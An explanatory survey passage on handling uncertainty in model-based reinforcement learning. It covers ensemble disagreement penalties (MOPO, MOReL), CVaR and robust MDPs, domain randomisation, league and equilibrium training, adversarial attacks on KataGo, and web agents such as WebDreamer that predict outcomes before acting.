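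Singh traces the problem to three causes. The spread was already too small one step ahead, before any errors could build up. Each head also shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so the heads can differ only in how they turn the same internal state into a prediction. In a test on a few sequences, five fully separate networks halved the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps but were still overconfident. Finally, the released code feeds the average prediction back to all five heads at every step, so their paths never separate and the spread cannot build up as the error does. Letting each head continue from its own predictions, as PETS does with its particles, raised the coverage at 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%.

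The noise estimate, the other half of the variance split, was faulty too. The code trains each head by drawing a random sample from its prediction and penalising the squared distance from the recorded outcome y. For a predicted mean μ and noise estimate σ, the average penalty is (μ − y)² + σ². This is always smallest when σ is zero, so σ shrinks during training however noisy the robot is. Li and colleagues took the low estimates as a sign that the robot's movements involve little chance, but the training method could explain them instead. PETS avoids this shrinkage by training its networks to give the recorded outcomes a high probability, which penalises a σ that is too small. The faulty estimate did not affect the policies, because the code never uses it in the reward.

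Singh partly corrected the error in size by fitting a separate multiplier for each horizon. On the released model, this brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to 68%. Large errors were still too common. At 100 steps, 84% of errors fell within two standard deviations instead of 95%. The correction was unreliable on recordings outside a model's training data.

### What happened to policies trained with the penalty

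A designer can compensate for a constant error in size by changing λ, but a single weight cannot correct a factor that rises from 6.6 to 31 within one rollout. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) then trained policies inside the released world model, altered copies of it, and new models. He tested the policies in his own physics simulation of ANYmal D, not on a real robot.

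In the audit, Singh also found that disagreement ranked errors well but did not match their size. In a stricter check of the ranking, he compared errors at the same depth in the rollout and controlled for differences between whole rollouts, and the correlation between disagreement and error fell to 0.42. He also tried resetting a rollout to the robot's true state when disagreement was high, but the same number of resets on a fixed schedule gave lower errors. Disagreement can therefore help identify which predictions are worse on average, yet be too imprecise to time an intervention.

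The disagreement penalty failed in a new world model that Singh trained on 6 million transitions. The heads disagreed by 0.46 on average while a reliable policy walked inside the released model, but by between 1.08 and 2.04 in Singh's new models. With the same penalty weight λ, the penalty in the 6-million-transition model outweighed any reward for walking. The policy learned to end its imagined episodes as soon as possible, so their length fell from 228 steps to 1. Singh attributes part of this to mistakes in how he trained the new models, but it still shows that a weight that works for one ensemble can ruin training in another.

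Disagreement was more useful for choosing between world models. Singh made 18 copies of the released model and trained each one slightly further on data from his physics simulation. All 18 became more accurate at predicting one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk properly. Ranking the models by eight-step error partly reversed their order by how well their policies walked. Singh then ran the reliable policy inside each model and measured how much the heads disagreed. Models with less disagreement tended to produce new policies that walked better, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Because all the copies descend from one model, this test may only measure how far the extra training had moved them from the original. It also requires a policy that already walks.

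## Policies that take uncertainty into account

Even a good estimate of uncertainty is useful only if the agent has a sound rule for acting on it. The simplest rule subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the predicted return. Suppose action A has a predicted return of 10 and an uncertainty of 4, while action B has a predicted return of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With a penalty weight of 1, A scores 6 and B scores 7.5, so the agent picks B. With a weight of 0.5, A scores 8 and B scores 7.75, so it picks A. The choice therefore depends on the weight, and switches at about 0.57.

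### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, applied such a penalty at every step of training. They worked on *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent has a fixed log and cannot collect more data. Their method trains an ensemble of world models on the log, then trains a policy on short rollouts, as MBPO does, but with the reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

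Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and λ is the penalty weight.

If u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, a policy's real return is guaranteed to be at least as high as its penalised return in the model. But this guarantee requires a large λ. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, λ has to be 99, and a model error of just 0.01 reduces the reward by 0.99, almost the largest reward the agent can earn in a step.

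No such bound is available for a neural network, so MOPO uses a substitute. Each model in the ensemble predicts how much the next state will vary, u is the largest of these predictions, and the user chooses λ. Yu and colleagues meant u to capture both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so MOPO also penalises randomness that the agent already understands. It would still penalise a commuter with 400 mornings of notes for using the drawbridge. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, methods of this type typically use disagreement between the models instead, which targets epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues trained their walking robot with a disagreement penalty.

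Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 logs from three simulated robots, and it outscored MBPO, which has no penalty, on 11 of them. MOPO could still learn new behaviour with the penalty. Trained on a log of a simulated cheetah running, it learned to jump while running. It scored 4,017 on the new task, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best episode in the log.

### Treating the unknown as failure

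Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, used a sharp boundary instead of a gradual penalty. Their method labels an action in a given state as unknown if any two models in the ensemble disagree about the result by more than a threshold. During training, every unknown action leads to an extra state, HALT, which the agent can never leave:

P_p(HALT | s, a) = 1 if (s, a) is unknown or s is HALT; otherwise the learned model applies

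r_p(s, a) = −κ if s is HALT; otherwise r(s, a)

With κ at 1 and γ at 0.99, reaching HALT has a value of −100. The rule addresses epistemic uncertainty because it relies only on disagreement. Its threshold matters as much as MOPO's weight. In the example with actions A and B, a threshold of 3 sends A to HALT, so the agent picks B, while a threshold of 5 penalizes neither action, so the agent picks A.

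Yu and colleagues argue that MOPO's gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. A commuter, for example, could take one unfamiliar street to reach a familiar motorway if the time saved outweighed the penalty, whereas MOReL would end the imagined trip at the first unknown junction.

The negative reward in HALT can be essential. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends rollouts in unknown regions, but with a reward of zero from then on. This deters an agent that expects positive rewards. But an agent that loses a point for every minute of a commute would learn to head for unknown regions, because ending the rollout stops the losses. Singh's walking policy similarly learned to end its imagined episodes as soon as possible.

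Kidambi and colleagues also calculated how much reward this caution can lose. If the best policy has to enter an unknown region after T steps, the possible loss is proportional to γ^T. With γ at 0.99, that factor is 0.90 if the policy has to enter after 10 steps and 0.007 if it has to enter after 500. They proved that no method limited to the log can do much better in the worst case, since the log contains no data from the unknown region.

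On a shared benchmark, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6. The two systems differ in other ways, so this does not show that a boundary works better than a penalty. Comparing MOReL with and without its safeguard is more informative. Learning was stable with the safeguard. Without it, the policies improved at first, but on three of the four simulated robots their performance could drop quickly after a few hundred updates, which suggests that they had begun to exploit the model.

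### Another explanation for the benchmark scores

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) questioned whether these penalties work by catching model errors. They replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and changed nothing else, which eliminated model error and reduced the penalties to zero. The methods failed completely in most environments, even though they should have improved.

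Sims and colleagues trace the failure to short rollouts. Suppose rollouts last five steps, and the agent can reach a certain state only on the fifth. Training uses that state's estimated value to update the value of the state before it, but never tries an action from the state itself, so nothing corrects the estimate. If the estimate is too high, the policy learns to head there, and the error spreads to other states. In one task, the estimated values would have required rewards of around 100 million, but the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10.

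Penalties on uncertain states also happen to keep the policy away from many of these misjudged states, so high benchmark scores are weak evidence that a penalty detects model errors. The walking robot provides better evidence, because its policies exploited the model when the penalty was too small. Sims and colleagues propose making the value estimates themselves pessimistic, which worked with both the learned model and the true one.

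### Planning for the worst share of outcomes

To limit the harm from aleatoric uncertainty, such as whether the drawbridge will be up tomorrow, an agent can minimise the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, define it for a cost Z as

CVaR_α(Z) = min over w of { w + E[max(Z − w, 0)] / α }

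where E is the average over chance. With α at 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible cost.

The worst half of mornings on the bridge route includes all the 30-minute trips, which are 20% of mornings, and enough 10-minute trips to make up the other 30%. Their average is (0.2 × 30 + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5, or 18 minutes. The ring road always takes 16 minutes, so a commuter with α at 0.5 takes the ring road. The bridge is better when α is above two-thirds.

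CVaR also protects against some errors in the model. Chow and colleagues proved that it equals the highest average loss an adversary can cause by multiplying the probability of any sequence of events by up to 1/α. With α at 0.5, the adversary can double the chance that the bridge is up from 20% to 40%, which makes the average 10 + 0.4 × 20, or 18 minutes again. This limit applies to the whole trip, so the adversary cannot double the chance of a delay at every bridge along a route. The adversary also cannot add events that the model gives zero probability, so if the commuter's notes contain no jams and the model rules them out, CVaR offers no protection against one.

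Optimising CVaR is harder than optimising an average. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that the reasoning behind the usual Bellman equation does not hold for CVaR. The right choice now can depend on how much has already gone wrong. Chow and colleagues solve this by treating α as part of the state and updating it after each event. A commuter who starts with α at 0.5 and finds the bridge up continues with α at 1, and so minimises the average time from there. If the bridge is down, α falls to 0.375 and the commuter becomes more cautious. In their experiments, they planned paths on a grid with thousands of states, far fewer than a robot faces.

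### Planning for the worst model

A *Markov decision process* is a problem defined by states, actions, rewards and transition dynamics. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the agent knows only that the true dynamics P belong to a set 𝒫, and it looks for the policy with the best guaranteed return:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P)

This objective addresses epistemic uncertainty. It still averages over random outcomes within each model, so it does not protect against bad luck when the model is right.

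The difference from CVaR appears as the commuter collects data. Suppose the bridge was up on 20% of the recorded mornings. The robust commuter considers every rate within two standard errors of that figure, which is up to 36% with 25 mornings recorded and up to 24% with 400.

| What the commuter minimises | Bridge, 25 mornings | Bridge, 400 mornings | Ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 14 min | 14 min | 16 min |
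| Average of the worst half (CVaR) | 18 min | 18 min | 16 min |
| Average under the worst plausible rate (robust) | 17.2 min | 14.8 min | 16 min |

The robust commuter takes the ring road after 25 mornings and the bridge after 400, because more data rules out the worst opening rates. With CVaR, the commuter takes the ring road both times, because more data does not change how often the bridge opens.

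Robust problems are easiest to solve when the set of possible dynamics is *rectangular*, meaning that an adversary can choose the worst dynamics separately for each state and action. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits two papers from 2005 with the version of the Bellman equation that applies in this case. But *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) calls rectangular sets quite conservative, because transition probabilities in many applications depend on shared causes. If one drawbridge opens at high tide and another at low tide, a rectangular set still allows both to be open at once.

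An example adapted from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows how much this pessimism can lower the guaranteed reward. An agent repeatedly chooses between two doors. One always leads to a room with a reward of 1 and the other to an empty room, but the agent does not know which is which. After each visit, it returns to the doors. A rectangular set allows both doors to lead to the empty room, so no policy can guarantee more than 0. If the set contains only the two real possibilities and γ is 0.9, choosing at random every time guarantees 2.37. An agent that chooses at random once, remembers the result and uses the right door from then on gets 4.29, out of a possible 4.74.

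Memory helps, but it also makes the problem harder. Grand-Clément shows that for general uncertainty sets, even computing one fixed policy's worst-case return can be NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Rectangular sets avoid this difficulty, but the policy must then guard against combinations that may never occur.

### The cost of too much caution

A policy that avoids everything the log does not cover will also miss good options. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) uses two slot machines in its simplest test. The log covers only the first, which pays out half the time, and the ensemble is about ten times as uncertain about the second. With a large enough penalty on uncertainty, the agent always plays the first machine, even if the second pays out every time.

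Ni and colleagues instead maximise the average return over all plausible models m, weighted by how probable the log makes them:

max over π of E[J(π, m)]

The policy also has a memory. The resulting agent tries the second machine briefly, then keeps playing whichever seems better. It does slightly worse than the cautious agent when the second machine is bad and much better when it is good. On 33 logs from standard benchmarks, the full method performed about as well as the leading cautious methods and had the best result on seven. It did particularly well with low-quality data, where copying the logged behavior gives poor results.

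The full method still uses disagreement, but only to decide when to stop a rollout. Its rollouts often last 64 to 512 steps. Such long rollouts reduce the overestimation that Sims and colleagues identified, because less of the predicted return depends on the value of the last state.

How cautious an agent should be depends partly on whether it can recover from a mistake. Experimenting does little harm when a mistake means one lost play, but it would be a bad idea for a commuter considering the farm track, and worse for a robot near a cliff.

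A cautious method can do badly for reasons other than over-caution. On one log of a hopping robot that included expert behaviour, MOPO scored 23.7, compared with 56.0 for MBPO and 111.9 for a policy that imitated the log. MOPO's penalty seems to have lowered its score here, but MOReL, which uses a stricter boundary, scored 108.7 on the same log. The cause may be how MOPO measures uncertainty, or it may be the value estimates. A designer who has only a log will struggle to find out, because comparing penalty weights properly requires running the resulting policies in the real world.

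### Unpredictable places and dangerous places

The most serious objection to these penalties is that they may measure the wrong thing. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026; a different Wang from the one who attacked KataGo) tested this with a simulated robot crossing a ten-metre-square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot measured distances with a 32-beam laser scanner, and an MPC planner compared 50 candidate sequences of ten steps each. Wang varied only the risk penalty, keeping the world model and planner the same. The table shows the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

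| Penalty weight | Model disagreement | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Distance to nearest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Penalising disagreement made collisions more common, apparently because the models disagreed mostly in places that were not dangerous. Over about 50,000 visited states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. Near moving obstacles it was slightly negative, at −0.06, because their motion was easy to predict once the robot had seen them. Disagreement was highest in open areas with little training data, so the penalty pushed the robot out of safe, open space and into narrow gaps between obstacles.

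These results come from one workshop paper, which used an ensemble of only three models. Each collision rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, and Wang gives no significance test for the rise from 26% to 34%. The evidence that disagreement did worse than the learned predictor is much stronger. The predictor cut the collision rate by about half, from 26% to 14%, although Wang describes this as an order-of-magnitude improvement. The predictor also learned from records of past collisions, which would be expensive to collect with real cars.

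The comparison also gave the direct measurements an advantage. Without a risk penalty, the planner's cost included only the distance to the goal and the size of its movements, so it did not penalise collisions. Disagreement had to serve as the collision cost, whereas MOPO subtracts its penalty from a reward that can already include one. The distance penalty used the obstacles' observed positions, which is close to measuring the failure itself.

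Wang limits the claim to tasks where the robot cannot observe everything and a small change in position can cause a crash. Wang accepts that uncertainty penalties work better in fully observed tasks with smooth dynamics. But many real robots work under the first set of conditions, so the objection still matters, and a penalty against model exploitation cannot replace a penalty for collisions.

Wang also proposes checking any risk signal against recorded outcomes before using it. One check is to calculate the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen collision above a randomly chosen safe case, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Disagreement scored 0.60, the learned predictor 0.97 and the distance to the nearest obstacle 1.00. Wang would reject any signal that scores below 0.65.

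### Uncertainty as a reason to look

Representing uncertainty can help even when the agent does not penalise it. In *EpicWorldModel*, Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026) had a robot look for the fridge in simulated kitchens. The fridge was often partly or wholly out of view at the start. LeWM, the model that Maes and colleagues tested on changed scenes, predicts a single future, so it may place the fridge wherever it usually stood in the training data. EpicWorldModel samples several possible futures for each plan, and the planner scores the plan against all of them.

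With the same number of candidate plans, the robot reached the fridge in 71.7% of 60 episodes using EpicWorldModel and 45.0% using LeWM. Sampling several futures takes extra computation, but giving LeWM more computation did not close the gap. In a smaller test, LeWM reached 58.3% with three times as many candidates. In a maze with a limited view, LeWM reached 74% with 20 times as many candidates, while two versions of EpicWorldModel reached 84% and 86%.

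Feng and colleagues then added a bonus for uncertainty, the opposite of MOPO's penalty. The planner minimises

D − β · U

where D measures how far the predicted futures are from a picture of the goal, U is the spread among those futures, and β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus raised success in the kitchens from 71.7% to 80.0%. When less than half of the fridge was visible at the start, success rose from one episode in six to five in six. When at least 95% of it was visible, success fell from 21 episodes in 22 to 19. These numbers are small, and they count arrivals at the fridge rather than collisions on the way, but the pattern makes sense. A robot that cannot see the fridge can learn where it is by turning around, at little risk. If finding out could wreck the robot, the same uncertainty would be a reason to stay away.

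## Policies made robust during training

Engineers can penalize uncertainty to change how an agent chooses its actions. They can also train the agent on many versions of the task, including hard ones. Once deployed, the policy needs only one pass through its network for each action. The commuter could likewise practise the drive in every kind of weather before starting the job. They would then have nothing to work out on the day, but no way to catch a mistake that practice had missed.

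### Randomising the simulator

*Domain randomisation* prepares a policy for a machine that the simulator describes imperfectly. Engineers list the properties they are unsure of, such as friction, weight and motor delay, and choose a range for each. At the start of every training episode, the simulator draws a value from each range. The policy never sees these values, so it has to learn behaviour that works across all of them. It maximises

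E[J(π, P_ξ)]

where ξ is the set of values drawn and P_ξ the transition dynamics they produce. This is an average over simulators, whereas a robust Markov decision process prepares for the worst one.

A car approaching a stationary lorry at 20 metres a second needs 40 metres to stop if it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and 50 metres on a wet road, where it can brake at only 4. A policy trained only with the stronger braking would learn to start braking 40 metres from the lorry and hit it in the rain. If the simulator varies the braking between 4 and 5, and a crash is penalised far more than a late arrival, the policy will learn to start at about 50 metres.

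On ice, the car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared. The randomised policy would still start braking 50 metres away and would hit the lorry at 14 metres per second. Extending the range down to 2 would prevent the collision, but the policy would start braking 100 metres away even on a dry road.

Adapting to the real system reduces this drawback. A policy with a memory of its recent actions and observations can touch the brakes early, detect how quickly the car slows, and time the rest of its braking accordingly. Engineers can also measure the real car, narrow the simulator's ranges around the measurements, and retrain the policy. Neither method helps with an effect that the simulator leaves out, such as brakes that fade as they heat up.

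Song and colleagues' racing policy completed 85% of its flights on a real drone. They credit domain randomisation with helping it cope with errors in their model of the drone. The policy's better objective also helped.

### Training against a population

Opponents, unlike physical conditions, look for a policy's weaknesses. The simplest way to prepare for them is *self-play*, in which a policy trains against its current self. This training can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that favours rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, each time forgetting how to beat the strategy it has left behind.

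Training against a pool of earlier versions discourages forgetting, because a policy that returns to rock will meet an old version that plays paper. But the pool contains only strategies that the policy has already passed through. AlphaStar, the StarCraft agent, therefore trained in a *league* that included agents whose job was to find weaknesses. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes its three kinds of agent:

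| Agent | Trains against | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and the whole league | Become the final player |
| Main exploiter | Current and earlier main agents | Find the main agent's weaknesses |
| League exploiter | The whole league | Find weaknesses that the league shares |

The trainers periodically reset the exploiters to a policy that imitated human players, so that they would find new weaknesses instead of refining attacks on old ones. Each weakness they found became part of the main agent's training. *AI and Wargaming* reports that the league ran for 14 days and that each agent experienced up to 200 years of play. It adds that AlphaStar reached its top rank only when training began with human demonstrations.

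OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, had a simpler pool of opponents. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes the agent as playing against its current self and a changing selection of its past versions. OpenAI Five started without human demonstrations, but its designers added rewards for intermediate achievements.

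Straka and colleagues asked whether a pool is necessary. They used only self-play and a reward for winning to train an agent for Generals.io, a strategy game in which players see only the area around their own territory. The same fixed network then played on the public ladder for two months. It came first in all ten weekly rankings and beat the player the community considers the best ever by 189 games to 67.

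The agent they deployed still drew on its past versions, because its parameters were averaged over roughly the last thousand training steps. They expected this to preserve skills against opponents that the newest version no longer met. After early training, the averaged network was consistently stronger than the newest one, by an average of 65 Elo points, or about 59% of games won. These results show that a league is not necessary for superhuman strength. They are weaker evidence about robustness, because KataGo was also far stronger than any human when a beginner-level adversary beat it.

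MAESTRO, a method described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), trains an agent against a population of opponents and chooses the opponent and environment together, because a weakness may appear only against a certain opponent in a certain environment.

### Learning a strategy that is hard to exploit

Populations counter the weaknesses that someone has found. Game theory offers a more general goal, the *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result against every opponent, even one that knows the strategy in advance. A strategy's *exploitability* is how far its worst average result falls below that guarantee.

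In the coin game described earlier, the first player scores 1 for two heads and 2 for two tails. Choosing heads two-thirds of the time guarantees the first player an average of 0.67. Choosing heads half the time averages 1 against an opponent who always plays tails, but only 0.5 against one who always plays heads. The exploitability of this second strategy is 0.17, the difference between 0.67 and 0.5.

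Ordinary learning tends to circle around the equilibrium. If the first player favours tails, the second learns to play heads, so the first switches to heads, and so on. *Magnetic mirror descent* damps these swings. In the form given in *NashDreamer* (2026), each update chooses the policy π that maximises

⟨Q, π⟩ − α · KL(π ‖ ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

Q holds the estimated return of each action, so the first term is the policy's expected return. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The second term pulls the policy towards a fixed reference ρ, the *magnet*, which usually gives every action the same probability. The third limits how far the policy can move from its current version, π_t.

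The magnet makes learning stable, but it also shifts the result. If both players in the coin game use it with α at 1, they settle where the first player chooses heads only 48% of the time, which guarantees 0.48. With α at 0.1, the first player chooses heads 64% of the time, which guarantees 0.64. Designers therefore reduce α during training, although *NashDreamer* reports that there seems to be no proof that this converges.

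The guarantee does not extend to traffic, which has many drivers who all lose in a crash. In large games, a trained neural network only approximates an equilibrium, and nobody can compute the error exactly.

### Stratego before and after search

Stratego was a hard test of equilibrium training. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, identifies the opponent's pieces by attacking them, and wins by capturing the flag. DeepMind (2022) built DeepNash to play Stratego without search, using a related training method that adds a term to the reward to pull the policy towards a reference policy. DeepMind described DeepNash's play as very hard to exploit and reported an all-time top-three rank on Gravon, an online Stratego site.

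That record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most players had left Gravon by then, and that DeepNash's opponents had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly because they did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, people who knew they were playing DeepNash won 9 of 28 games, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

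Sokota and colleagues then built Ataraxos, which trains by self-play and also searches before each move. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The researchers had told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt to him, and they spread the games over three weeks so that he could study it. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

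Search had seemed unworkable in Stratego because the established methods account for every set of cards or pieces the opponent might have. Texas hold'em poker has 1,326 possible hands, but Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces. Ataraxos uses a *belief network* to generate likely arrangements instead of listing them all. The network is trained on self-play games in which the true pieces are known. For each possible move, the program plays the game forward from a sample of these arrangements, using its own policy for both sides, and averages the value network's estimates of the resulting positions.

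Ataraxos treats the averages as Q, makes one more update of the kind shown above for the current decision only, and draws its move from the updated policy instead of simply picking the move with the best average. *Reinforcement Learning* lists the steps under the name magnetic mirror descent search. In the matches, Ataraxos simulated 1,000 continuations of up to 40 moves each and took about 1.3 seconds per move.

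| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Network without search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search that assumes the opponent has moved at random | 2,148 |
| Search with no limit on departing from the network | 1,733 |

Full search adds 123 points, enough to score about 67% against the network alone. In the last row, search without the term that keeps the new policy close to the old one makes the program much worse than not searching. Sokota and colleagues explain that the program then adapts to quirks of the network that plays the simulated opponent, and real opponents do not share those quirks. The first player in the coin game made a similar mistake by assuming that the opponent's strategy would stay fixed.

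Ataraxos therefore depends on both its training and its search. The search is limited because it copies a single training update and cannot keep improving with unlimited computing time. The matches are good evidence that a determined human expert could not exploit Ataraxos within 20 games, but a trained adversary would be a harder test.

### Three defences for KataGo

Training an adversary gives a lower bound on a policy's exploitability, since the best possible opponent would do at least as well. A failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness. When *Approximate exploitability* (2020) tested a chess program, the attacker beat an early version but not later ones, probably because the attacker never won a game against them to learn from.

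Tseng and colleagues studied three defences, using such attacks to test whether training could protect Go programs from the cyclic attack. Go should be a favourable case, because the programs are already far stronger than people, there are few legal moves, and a novice can quickly learn to defend against the attack.

KataGo's developer had already introduced the first. Since December 2022, some of KataGo's training games have started from positions in which a ring is in danger, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary.

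For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo to beat the current adversary, then retrained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play.

For the third, they changed the network's design. KataGo used a *convolutional* network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested this might make large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reaches the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits per move.

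They then trained new adversaries against all three.

| Defence | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
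| Nine-round arms race | The same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Training the adversaries usually took much less computation than training the programs they beat. The gift adversary took 6% of its victim's training computation, the last adversary in the arms race 26%, and the separately trained one less than 5%.

In the gift attack, which was new, the adversary leads KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo would normally capture one in return, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids it, so a group of the adversary's stones survives when it should have died. A defence aimed at rings had not fixed this weakness.

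People could also use some of the new attacks. According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page of the project's annotated games, Pelrine used the larger ring to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits after only two failed attempts. He won with the gift attack only against a network that was not searching ahead.

The vision transformer result rules out convolution as the cause of the weakness, though a different or much larger design might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program whose only opponent makes the same misjudgements has little chance to discover them, which is the problem AlphaStar's exploiters were meant to solve. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training with a population or towards an equilibrium might remove the weakness, but tested neither.

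### What training covers and what search rechecks

Finding attacks on KataGo took 18 times as much computation as training it to resist them. Each version in the arms race learned to beat the adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and the final version also beat all the earlier adversaries. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, if researchers can find attacks with less computation or make training against each attack protect against more of the others.

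So far, the lessons learned in training have generalized poorly. The adversaries in the arms race mostly varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. People find these differences minor and can defend against all of them in much the same way, but KataGo had to learn to handle the variants almost one at a time. Its defense worked only in positions sampled during training and others very close to them, just as the car was robust only to the road surfaces in its simulator.

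A policy acting alone cannot check its choice of action when it meets conditions that training didn't cover. A car on ice brakes the way it learned to, without first predicting whether it will stop short of the lorry ahead. Search makes this kind of check for every move, so it can sometimes correct a mistake that training didn't address.

The separately trained adversary almost always lost once the hardened KataGo searched eight times as much, and training the adversary further did not help it, even after 1,401 GPU-days. By contrast, the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the unhardened network at the higher search setting. Extra search helped much less against the last adversary in the arms race.

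Training can also make search more effective. *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a forum thread in which KataGo's developer seems to take part, describes a ring position where the policy head's probability for the correct move rose from 2% to 7.8% over three successive networks. In the earlier example, where an untried move looked 0.2 worse than the favourite, such a rise would reduce the number of visits before the search first tried the move from about 100 to about 7. The developer adds that a few visits are enough only because the networks had already learned to judge the positions that follow.

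KataGo's *Extra Networks* page indicates that training on known blind spots continued after these tests, through 2025. The project's training log records that the main run switched in August and September 2026 to transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient than the older ones. Nobody appears to have published an adversarial test of any network newer than May 2024, so it is not known whether the newer networks resist attacks better. More training on rings should help against the attacks already found, but the vision transformer's losses are a reason not to expect much from the new design alone.

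## Language-model agents that predict outcomes before acting

Checking an action before taking it is especially important for an agent that places orders or sends e-mails. Such an agent usually runs on a large language model, which reads the current web page or screen and writes the next action. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed also using a language model for the check, by having it predict in words what a click will do before the agent clicks.

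### Why web agents cannot search a live site

Researchers have built web agents that use tree search, but only where they can undo what the agent does. The benchmark VisualWebArena provides private copies of a shopping site, a classifieds site and a forum. A tree-search agent explores a copy by clicking through it. To try another branch, it resets the copy and repeats the actions that led to the earlier page. Gu and colleagues point out that an agent on a live site cannot go back this way after it has submitted an order, created an account or changed a privacy setting.

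Web agents face two obstacles to lookahead search besides resetting. An agent can type any text into a search box, so it has no complete list of possible actions. It also sees only part of the state. A shop's page does not show what is in the shop's database or what other customers are doing, so two pages that look identical may respond differently to the same click.

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a *text world model*, which takes a state and a possible action and returns a written prediction of the next state. The agent uses this prediction in place of the live site. In text-based games, where states are short, trained models predict the whole next state with about 99% accuracy, though errors still compound over a long rollout. A web page's code is much longer, but a click usually changes only a few elements, so many web agents predict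 only the change.

### Propose, predict, score, act

WebDreamer, the agent that Gu and colleagues built, repeats this cycle:

1. A language model proposes several actions for the current page and drops any that look irrelevant.
2. For each remaining action, a language model describes what would change. To look further ahead, it can also imagine a next action and its result.
3. A language model rates each predicted outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer averages the ratings over several predictions.
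4. The agent carries out the action with the highest average, reads the new page and starts again.

In one example on a shopping site, WebDreamer's candidate actions were clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into the search box. It clicked "Electronics", which scored highest at 0.8. This cycle of predicting outcomes, scoring actions and taking the best one is a form of model-predictive control that describes states in sentences. WebDreamer worked best when it looked only one action ahead.

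The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed. The last two benchmarks use live websites, and the three versions of WebDreamer differ only in their world model.

| Agent | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 17.6% | 26% | 20.2% |
| Tree search | 26.2% | not feasible | not feasible |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o as world model | 23.6% | 37% | 25.0% |
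| WebDreamer, small general model | 17.2% | 31% | 19.2% |
| WebDreamer, same small model after training | 21.9% | 35% | 24.0% |

On VisualWebArena, WebDreamer with GPT-4o achieved about 70% of tree search's gain. It took two to three times as long per task as the agent without prediction, while tree search took 9 to 12 times as long. Its gains on live sites were 11 tasks out of 100 and 5 out of 104, and the second is small enough that it could easily be chance.

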